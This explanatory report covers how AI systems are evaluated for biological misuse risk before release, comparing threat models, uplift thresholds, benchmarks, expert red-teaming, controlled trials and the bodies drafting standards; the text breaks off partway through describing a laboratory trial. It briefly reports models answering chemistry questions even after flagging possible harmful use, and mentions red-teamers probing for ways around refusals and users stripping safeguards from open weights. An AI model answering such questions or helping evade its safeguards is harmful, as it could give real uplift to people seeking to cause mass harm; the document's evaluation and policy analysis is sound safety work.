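# Standards for testing AI systems for biological risk before release: language models, biological models and autonomous laboratories

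## What is a biorisk evaluation, and what would a standard for one settle?

A biorisk evaluation tests whether an AI system would help someone cause serious harm with a biological agent or toxin. Biorisk covers both deliberate misuse and accidents in legitimate research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats the first as a matter of biosecurity and calls the second biosafety. The largest AI developers run these tests before they release a model, sometimes with outside specialists, and the results affect what they release. In 2025 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

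The central quantity in this work is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do or help someone do. The least expensive form is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. More expensive forms include red-teaming, in which experts probe the system as a hostile user would, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters, access rules and monitoring keep a capability from being misused. The two kinds of evaluation can support opposite conclusions about risk, since a model may know a great deal about virology and still be hard to misuse.

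### Three kinds of system

A language model is a general-purpose AI model that works mainly through text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools and lets it take a series of actions. The worry about language models is that they could enable more people to attempt harm. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued this from history, noting that several past weapons efforts, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, were hindered by gaps in knowledge or skill that a language model might have filled. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, interviewed more than 30 experts and found them divided, with some expecting a language model to add little to what a search engine provides. Later trials have found that language models help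 people more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work.

A biological model, also called a biological design tool or biodesign tool, is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Sandbrink worried that these models could raise the ceiling of harm, because a skilled team might use one to design an agent worse than anything in nature. This is still a forecast. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it worked, though researchers have produced working AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Many designs fail, and finding the ones that work takes a laboratory and people who know how to use it.

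In an autonomous laboratory, AI plans experiments and robots carry them out with little human work in between. Such a laboratory could replace hands-on skill, which written protocols don't fully capture. Lack of that skill has long held back people who had the right documents. Carter and colleagues reported in 2023 that work with living material was much harder to automate than chemistry. In 2026, Chan and colleagues cited BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI agents, which grew and maintained cells about as well as people did by hand.

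A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely for a fee, with or without AI planning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes users who specify experiments through software, and notes that this suits work that fits an established set of operations. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out that a customer can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another. This distance is part of the difficulty for regulators.

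These three tracks are a way of sorting the subject and do not correspond to any one organisation's testing programme. The division of evaluation questions comes from *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), a draft white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit. Carter and colleagues had sorted the technology in the same way for NTI a year earlier. According to the 2024 agenda, developers were already testing language models, but there had been "very little discussion" of how to evaluate risk from biodesign tools and "almost no discussion" of how to do so for automated science.

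The split is useful because the three have different makers and users, and so need different tests. Its obvious weakness is that people combine them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026), counts five kinds of system and wants policy to treat them as "an interactive ecosystem". It proposes federal rules for models and laboratories that exceed set thresholds "independently or when combined". The objection is a good one, because if a language model can operate a biological model on behalf of a beginner, a regulator who knows that each passed its own test still knows little about the pair.

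### From threat model to release decision

An evaluation starts with a threat model: an account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the risk as

$$\text{Risk} = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P_{\text{success}}$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $H$ the harm if it does. An attempt has to pass through several stages, so its chance of success is a product,

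$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

in which each $p_i$ is the chance of clearing a stage after clearing all the earlier ones. The product explains why a high score on a knowledge test need not mean high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of getting the planning right from 0.5 to 1, while the chance of clearing all the physical stages stays at 0.01. Overall success goes from 0.5% to 1%. It has doubled, and it is still small. Anterola and colleagues add two cautions. Where a stage has several alternative routes, a simple product understates the risk, and laboratory automation and biological models may wear down the physical stages that keep the total low.

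The evaluator then picks tests that bear on particular stages. Laws and treaties forbid the most direct test, asking volunteers to make a weapon, and publishing its results could spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers therefore use what Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The developer compares the test score with a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk that requires a stated response. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections.

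Two careful developers can make different choices at every step of an evaluation and reach different decisions about the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose both test a model on a harmless task, growing a pure colony of a yoghurt bacterium from a dried sample. Each recruits beginners, and in both trials 45% of those who use the model succeed. Developer A gives its comparison group a search engine, and 30% succeed. Developer B gives its comparison group only printed manuals, and 15% succeed. Both companies have promised extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of success. A finds that the model multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and releases it without extra safeguards, while B finds that it multiplies the rate by 3 and delays release until the safeguards are ready.

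Other choices would have had the same effect. If both had used the search engine but B had set its threshold at a gain of ten percentage points, they would have drawn different conclusions from the same result. If B had recruited biology graduates, most of whom can grow yoghurt bacteria unaided, it might have found almost no uplift. Giving credit for partial progress would have changed the score. Testing the model with its refusals switched on would also have changed it, because the trial would then have measured capability and safeguards together.

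One model might not fall on the same side of every published threshold, even though the thresholds are worded similarly. Anterola and colleagues compare the three best-known. OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to novices relative to the "baseline of tools available in 2021", that is, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that would significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" and has no baseline year. Google DeepMind's is "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is an outcome, so applying it requires an estimate of $N$ and $H$ as well as a test of the model.

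Anthropic has acknowledged a problem with the wording of its upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In April 2026, Anterola and colleagues report, it wrote that "many models already" give significant help if the threshold is read literally. It still judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not cross the threshold. Two months later it judged the same of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

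The last step does not follow mechanically from the score either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's rule at the time, which allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the threshold, or one past it if the required safeguards were in place. The April 2026 version no longer names in advance the tests that would show a crossing, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not risen significantly. A developer can also choose a middle course such as trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public.

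### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a bad release decision by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. It loses these options if it releases open weights, the parameters that let anyone run and alter the model, so the test before release is the last one that can change the outcome. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call the distribution of such models "effectively irreversible", and Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards.

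It also has to cover more because, as Chan and colleagues point out, software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable than the bare model, and anyone can add that software later if the weights are open. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how a model is released: 1 if the public reaches it through the developer's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the weights are open. Nobody has measured these factors. Anterola and colleagues assumed the values they use, and they apply them only to cyberattacks.

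This is normal for biological models, because academic scientists build many of them and expect to share their work. Google DeepMind at first restricted AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Testing before release therefore often matters most for systems whose developers have the least practice in doing it.

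### What different standards would settle

"A standard for biorisk evaluation" could mean at least six things. In the yoghurt trial each would settle a different question.

| Kind of standard | What it would settle between Developers A and B |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Who counts as a beginner, and what "uplift" means |
| Test method | What the comparison group may use, how many people take part, how to score them |
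| Reporting standard | What each company must disclose about how it ran the trial and what it found |
| Threshold | How large a gain makes extra safeguards due |
| Management system | Who in each company orders the trial, reviews it and signs off the release |
| Conformity assessment | How a company shows that it met the standard, and who else may check |

The rest of a standard depends on shared terms. In *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced its general safety benchmark, the industry and academic consortium MLCommons called an agreed set of hazards "the essential first step to building a common language". In biology, Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers still lack clear, consistent boundaries around the capabilities that create the most risk.

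Test methods seem the most promising thing to standardize first. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI, has listed shared testing practices among the matters "urgently needed and ready for standardization". With a common method, A and B would have used the same comparison group and could have argued only about the threshold.

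Performance thresholds are harder to standardize. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a general AI standard can prescribe methods and records but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, so each field needs its own profile. For biology, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold but concluded that there was too little evidence to support one.

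Management-system standards for AI already exist. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an auditable system for running an organisation's AI work and ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on managing risk. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), standards of this type govern whether risk management happens but don't address what testing reveals about the system. Developers A and B could both pass an audit of their procedures and still disagree about the model, so a certificate of this kind doesn't show a buyer that the model's biorisk is low.

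The same standard can also be either voluntary or binding. Developers can drop a voluntary standard, and the main risk is to their reputation. Most AI testing for biorisk in the United States is still voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, and companies have written their own frameworks.

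A standard cited in a contract or grant binds anyone who wants the money. On November 5, 2026, the White House used this approach for synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must now buy from certified suppliers, and NIST is to write the standards and test protocols. The rule does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, and for the most part it does not cover developers of AI models.

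A standard cited in law applies even to companies that don't seek contracts or grants. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness from certain systems without saying how to measure them, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. If a law on biorisk testing worked the same way, the committee that chose whether to compare models with a search engine or with printed manuals would in effect decide which models need safeguards.

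## Which organisations are writing the standards, and with what authority?

Several bodies have begun work on how to test AI for biorisk, but nearly everything they have produced is a draft, a plan or voluntary guidance. NIST has gone furthest in describing how a test should run, but developers don't have to follow its advice. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has power over developers because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has hired contractors to build its biological tests. An industry association has described what its members' thresholds have in common, and an international working group plans to produce shared terms and a reporting template. Most of this work is about language models, with some on biological models and almost none on autonomous laboratories.

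### NIST and CAISI

NIST's testing centre started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the agency's term for AI. Much of the centre's work on biology appeared under the name CAISI.

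In an early step, the institute asked the public in October 2024 for information on "chem-bio AI models", as FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reported. It asked about benchmarks and other evaluation tools, ways to reduce the security risks, and what happens when two models interact. Answers were due by December 3. Such a request only collects views, and the guidance NIST published about a month after the deadline left out biological models.

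That guidance is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually called AI 800-1. It gives developers seven voluntary objectives, from identifying how someone might misuse a model to disclosing how they manage the risk. It applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. NIST took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order, which requires tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and usefulness in many contexts. Evo 2 is large enough, with 40 billion parameters according to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, but it was trained only on DNA, so the definition probably doesn't cover it. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST calls protein design models and similar systems important potential sources of risk, but notes that evaluating them usually requires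 other methods. The appendix then focuses on models that work as assistants.

The appendix describes four types of test for those assistants: automated benchmarks, tasks in which the model must give usable guidance, assessment by experts, and uplift studies. NIST considers laboratory work the most reliable evidence but also the hardest to get, because it is expensive and dangerous. It therefore suggests substitutes, such as having people make a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one.

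A developer with little money can instead compare its model with a better-studied one. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives enough uplift to matter for making a virus. Model B scores well below A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This reasoning is weak because nobody knows how far A exceeds the level of uplift that matters, so B could score well below A and still give enough help to matter. The comparison would be much stronger if laboratory studies had found A to be safe.

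The advice on uplift studies is more solid. NIST recommends matching the participants to the attacker in the threat model and testing their skills on the first day instead of relying on what they report. It also recommends looking closely at the best performers, since a few people who gain a lot may matter more than a small average gain. But NIST words most of its recommendations as things that organisations "can" do, and it doesn't specify what the comparison group may use. Developers A and B could both have followed this advice, yet their yoghurt trials disagreed because one comparison group had a search engine and the other had printed manuals.

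AI 800-1 has been through two rounds of public comment. NIST says more than 70 experts responded to the first draft, from July 2024. In the second round, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked for more detail in the biological appendix and more emphasis on the risk that someone could resurrect an extinct pathogen. The January 2025 text is still marked as a draft, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it that month.

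The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a new mandate to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to build and update such evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions. Under the plan, NIST and other science agencies are also to develop the science of measuring AI. Hopkins, writing for the Johns Hopkins centre, welcomed these measures but warned CAISI against running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm, as she thought the leading companies were already doing. She would start from the outcomes that matter most, pandemics above all, work back to the capabilities that could cause them, and only then design tests.

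Hopkins also wanted CAISI to offer evaluations to the developers of a very small number of biological models, chosen by features such as training data and computing power. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposed that CAISI test the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. It pointed out that the administration behind the Action Plan had also proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI.

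NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's current mandate, which still rests on voluntary agreements that developers can decline. Under these agreements, the centre leads unclassified evaluations, with biosecurity among its named concerns, and it helps industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, and it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But an assessment that depends on public weights comes too late to affect the decision to release them.

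Outside specialists do part of the work. Signature Science, a Texas consulting firm, announced in October 2025 that CAISI had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks for up to $3 million (Signature Science, 2025). The firm says the benchmarks are for testing both specialised biological models and general-purpose models before release. CAISI has therefore chosen a contractor to cover specialised biological models, which AI 800-1 leaves to other methods.

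The data company Scale AI produced the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI in October 2026, 20 months after the two announced their agreement. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry, which the government chose to cover first. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

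NIST's newer drafts are about evaluation methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, deals with how to run benchmarks on language models and agents. Another publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of test results. NIST announced the draft most relevant to biorisk testing on November 24, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until February 22, 2027, so developers will release models for some months before the text is final.

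One set of NIST's biosecurity standards, those for synthesis screening, will be binding under the White House policy of November 2026 because a funding rule relies on them. NIST itself has no more power over DNA suppliers than over AI companies. No funding rule yet relies on AI 800-1.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, and it too has no statutory power to make a developer submit one. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it ran pilot studies with its American counterpart. NIST reports that models did better on tasks with DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use bioinformatics software. Unless a standard specifies which tools a model may use, the two institutes could get different scores from the same model.

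The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on October 24, 2026, is meant to defend against outbreaks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent nonprofit, and the announcement gives it no part in setting standards for AI models. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely as computing, credits and access to their models. If ministers later asked the lab to evaluate models as well, it would be evaluating the products of two of its main backers.

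The EU AI Office is commissioning its tests through a tender. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that designs biological tests for AI, announced in February that it was part of the consortium that won the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium, which also includes SaferAI and GovAI. Over three years, SecureBio is to fit existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test on problems in virology experiments, into the Commission's assessment framework. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and measure human experts' performance for comparison with models' scores.

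These tests are for frontier models, so they mostly don't cover biological models or autonomous laboratories. SecureBio has no legal authority, and the AI Act does not name its tests. But a developer that expects a regulator to run a particular test has good reason to run it first, whatever the voluntary guidance recommends, so the contractors' choices could become a standard in practice well before any committee adopts one.

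SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI, and in 2025 it briefed CAISI staff who were "working on bio-related standards". It gives technical advice to the working group that NTI and Concordia AI convene. This overlap could make American and European testing more alike without a treaty or formal standard. It also means that if SecureBio's tests miss something, several authorities may miss it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

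The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the biological thresholds that these six companies had published by May 2025 and finds that they share a core criterion in some form, which is whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum has also published proposals on reporting and a classification of biological tests.

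The agreement is limited. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could reliably "produce and deploy" a weapon, while Anthropic's covered significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. As the thresholds are worded, a model that greatly helps a beginner with production but not with deployment could cross Anthropic's and stay under Amazon's.

The Forum acknowledges a larger gap. Every threshold depends on an undefined word such as "significant" or "meaningful", so developers must use their own judgement. The members have not agreed on a baseline either. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available now. With a moving baseline, each new model may add only a little to the one before, so no single release looks alarming while the total help available keeps growing. A fixed year avoids this, but the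 Forum thinks it may prove too rigid as the world changes.

Members can also change their thresholds without each other's approval. In May 2025 Anthropic was comparing its models with the online resources available in 2023. The version of the threshold that Anterola and colleagues examined a year later had no baseline year. The change may have been sensible, but under a common standard Anthropic would have had to convince someone else of that before making it.

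### The working group of NTI and Concordia AI

Developers and evaluators in China, Europe and the United States have developed their methods largely separately. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have set up a group to compare them. Its members come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological evaluations. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the group plans to cover general-purpose models, biological models and the interactions between them. It will focus on deliberate misuse, not accidents, and will not initially cover autonomous laboratories.

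The group expects to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations with common terms, and a template for reporting results. NTI describes the reporting work as a minimum baseline, and all of it is voluntary. In one of the group's examples, the same model can score differently when the tester sets its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max". Evaluators don't always report the setting, so a reader who sees two different scores may conclude that one evaluator made a mistake.

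NTI acknowledges that better reporting can show when two evaluators used different procedures, but cannot show that their tests measure the same thing. If Developers A and B had filled in the same template, everyone would have seen that their comparison groups differed, but somebody would still have had to decide which group was right.

A planned exercise addresses that problem more directly. Members will use the same published or hypothetical test result to decide what safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. The organisers then want to find out whether members' answers differ because they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different thresholds. This seems the most useful item on the list, because each cause needs a different remedy. Common reporting may settle a dispute over the evidence, but it would not resolve a disagreement between two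 organisations that tolerate different amounts of risk.

The group will not certify evaluations, audit companies or make release decisions. Members meet by invitation, the list of names is private, and they may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. The restriction to public information probably makes it possible for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but it also excludes unpublished results, which may be the best evidence of whether two methods agree.

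### How the bodies compare

ISO and IEC, the formal international standards organisations that published the two AI management standards described earlier, have authority because contracts and laws around the world can refer to their documents. CAISI's mandate includes working with NIST staff to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards, so NIST's drafts may matter abroad even while they remain voluntary in the US.

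| Body | Output | Track | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Request for information on chemical and biological models | Biological models | Closed December 2024 | None |
| NIST and CAISI | AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk | Language models | Second public draft, January 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST and CAISI | SP 2400-801, on evaluating uplift | People's use of AI systems | Draft, open for comment until February 2027 | Voluntary |
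| CAISI | National security evaluations | Mainly language models; one contractor's remit includes biological models | Under way | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model testing, including joint pilots with the US | Language models | Under way | No power to compel a developer |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Threat detection, vaccines and treatments | None of the three | Announced October 2026 | None |
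| EU AI Office | Biological tests built by the FAR.AI consortium | Language models | Three-year project, announced February 2026 | The Office enforces the AI Act; the Act does not name the tests |
| Frontier Model Forum | Summary of members' biological thresholds | Language models | Published | Voluntary; each member sets its own threshold |
| NTI and Concordia AI | Common terms and a reporting template | Language models, biological models and the two combined | Planned, August 2026 | Voluntary |
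| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, on managing AI | Any organisation that uses AI | Published | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them |

The closest thing to a rule for autonomous laboratories comes from a company, OpenAI. Its "Critical" threshold, as the Forum recorded it, covers a model that someone could connect to equipment to make a dangerous biological agent with no human intervention. The threshold applies only to OpenAI's own models, so the company that owns the robots has no obligations under it.

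### Should the industry write the standards?

The best argument for letting developers write the standards is that they know the most about the models. NIST says in AI 800-1 that a model's first developer has the most insight into its design and can act before anyone else has access. Developers can also update tests faster, which matters because a government standard that fixed its test questions in 2025 would measure very little by now. A company can revise its tests between one model and the next, whereas CAISI and Scale needed 20 months for a first benchmark and NIST's uplift guidance is still out for comment.

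Besides knowing the model, an evaluator has to know what an attacker would try and where attackers usually fail. Governments keep much of that information secret, so NIST suggests that developers consult federal agencies about who the likely attackers are and what has stopped them. NIST also warns that some developers lack the expertise to assess weapons risks. If companies alone wrote the standards, the weakest part would be the threat model, on which every later step depends.

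The more familiar objection is that a company that writes its own test has a stake in passing it, because failure means delay and expensive safeguards. This matters even when the company acts in good faith, since "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning and someone has to choose one, often with a release date approaching. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Under a Belfer Center proposal, licensed private auditors would enforce the safeguards, the government would define the outcomes, and NIST or CAISI would supply technical standards. Even Anthropic has moved in this direction. Under the framework it proposed in June 2026, developers would test their own models but answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

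There is also a practical reason to keep at least some tests from developers, because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests, with questions that no model has seen. A developer could help design such a test but could not hold the questions.

Developers A and B had the same threshold but reached opposite decisions because of a choice of method. The usual compromise, in which industry writes the methods and government sets the thresholds, therefore leaves industry with choices that can reverse a result. A better division would give those choices, along with the threshold, to a body with no stake in the release. That body would decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use and what counts as success. Developers could keep most of the rest, including how to get the best performance out of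 their own models, since they know more about that than anyone else.

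## How is a language model tested for biological uplift?

Developers test language models for biological uplift with benchmarks, expert red-teaming and controlled trials in which people attempt a task. The Frontier Model Forum classifies biological tests by these three methods and by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate steps of the work. It also divides hazardous knowledge by the stage at which an attacker would need it, from the first idea to the release of an agent and beyond.

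Controlled trials are the only direct measure of uplift, because they test what people achieve with the model, while benchmarks and red-teaming test only the model itself. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on benchmarks and red-teaming. They usually run all these tests after training the model to follow instructions but before adding safeguards, because they want to know what it could do if the safeguards failed.

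### Benchmarks

A program usually marks the answers to a benchmark, so the test is cheap and easy to repeat, and anyone can compare the percentage scores across models and over time. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about their tests (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It found nothing published by four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether they tested for biorisk.

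The public benchmarks that came up most often include the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and LAB-Bench. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Epoch AI judged many of them closer to a science quiz than to real work. LAB-Bench tests skills that a research assistant would need. In one part, the model has to find errors planted in published protocols. This is an odd test of misuse, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

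Epoch AI put the most weight on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

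A model's score depends partly on the question format. An evaluator can ask SecureBio's questions as single choice, as "select every correct statement", or as open questions marked against a rubric, and models have scored lower on the select-all version than on the open one. A blind guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time if exactly one option is correct, but only about 3% of the time if any combination could be correct. A standard would therefore have to specify the format as well as the benchmark.

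Most of these tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and a better model can't score noticeably higher. Epoch AI found that models were below expert level on most public biorisk benchmarks in early 2023 but had close to perfect scores on most of them by 2025. It named the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception among the three, although models had already passed the experts' average score on it.

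A saturated benchmark may still contain useful questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, looked for them with item response theory, which gives each question its own difficulty. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

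$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take $a_i = 1$. For a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73%. For a model already five units above, the same improvement raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%, which no realistic number of questions would detect.

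Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks were saturated, but a set of harder ones still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A plain average over all the questions could hide those gains, because every model gets the many easy questions right. Retiring old questions therefore seems a better response to saturation than abandoning benchmarks.

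SecureBio combines several benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. The benchmarks cover skills from solving laboratory problems to writing code that runs laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index across successive generations of models. But some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards make them refuse risky questions. The lower score may be right for the version the public uses, but it would understate what the model could do for a person who got past the safeguards. SecureBio also tests refusals separately with a tool called BioTIER.

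Epoch AI argues that a model probably adds little risk if it scores badly even with its refusals switched off. A high score alone is harder to interpret, because the model might help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers choose their questions as they go, so they can follow up a promising answer or look for a way around a refusal, and can uncover dangers that no benchmark covers. The Forum sees two distinctive uses for the method, exploring new risks and testing safeguards under attack. The experts report what they got the model to do and judge how much it would help someone, often without giving a percentage score.

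A single success proves that the model can give a certain kind of help. It doesn't show how often a beginner would get that help, or whether a search engine would have supplied it too. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make this objection: red-teaming gives no stable basis for deciding whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public tools do. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

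Red-teaming that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the result depends on who was trying and how hard. Epoch AI complained that developers often didn't report who did the red-teaming or whether they had done enough to draw out the model's full abilities. A virologist knows what to ask next and notices a wrong answer, so may get far more out of a model than a beginner would. Expert red-teaming is therefore a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but it doesn't measure uplift for novices well.

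A comparison group fixes part of the problem. In an early RAND study, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, 15 red teams planned biological attacks. RAND randomly gave some teams the internet alone and others the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. The Forum lists this study under both red-teaming and controlled studies.

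### Controlled trials and chance

The organisers of a controlled trial randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system. This makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their results comes from the AI system or from chance. Ruling out chance takes many participants, especially when few of them succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has 80 people in each group. Eight succeed with AI and four without. The success rates are 10% and 5%, so the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

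$$0.10 - 0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{80} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{80}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.08,$$

or from about −3 to +13 points. The matching interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 6.4. The AI system may have made people less likely to succeed, or it may have made them six times as likely. The trial can neither confirm nor exclude a doubling.

Now suppose the developer, like Developers A and B, has promised extra safeguards if its model at least doubles a beginner's success rate. Its best estimate is exactly 2, which meets the threshold. If the promise applies only once someone has proved a doubling, the developer doesn't have to add the safeguards, because the lower end of the interval is below 2. If it applies until someone has ruled out a doubling, the developer must add them, because the upper end is above 2. A standard would have to specify which rule applies,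 because published thresholds don't.

A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but the number of participants needed grows quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, the organisers would need about 430 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% would take fewer than 60 per group. An easier task therefore gives a more precise result, but one less relevant to the risk being assessed.

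### What the laboratory trials found

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half the participants came from biological fields. They had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave the goal of each task but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose the materials themselves.

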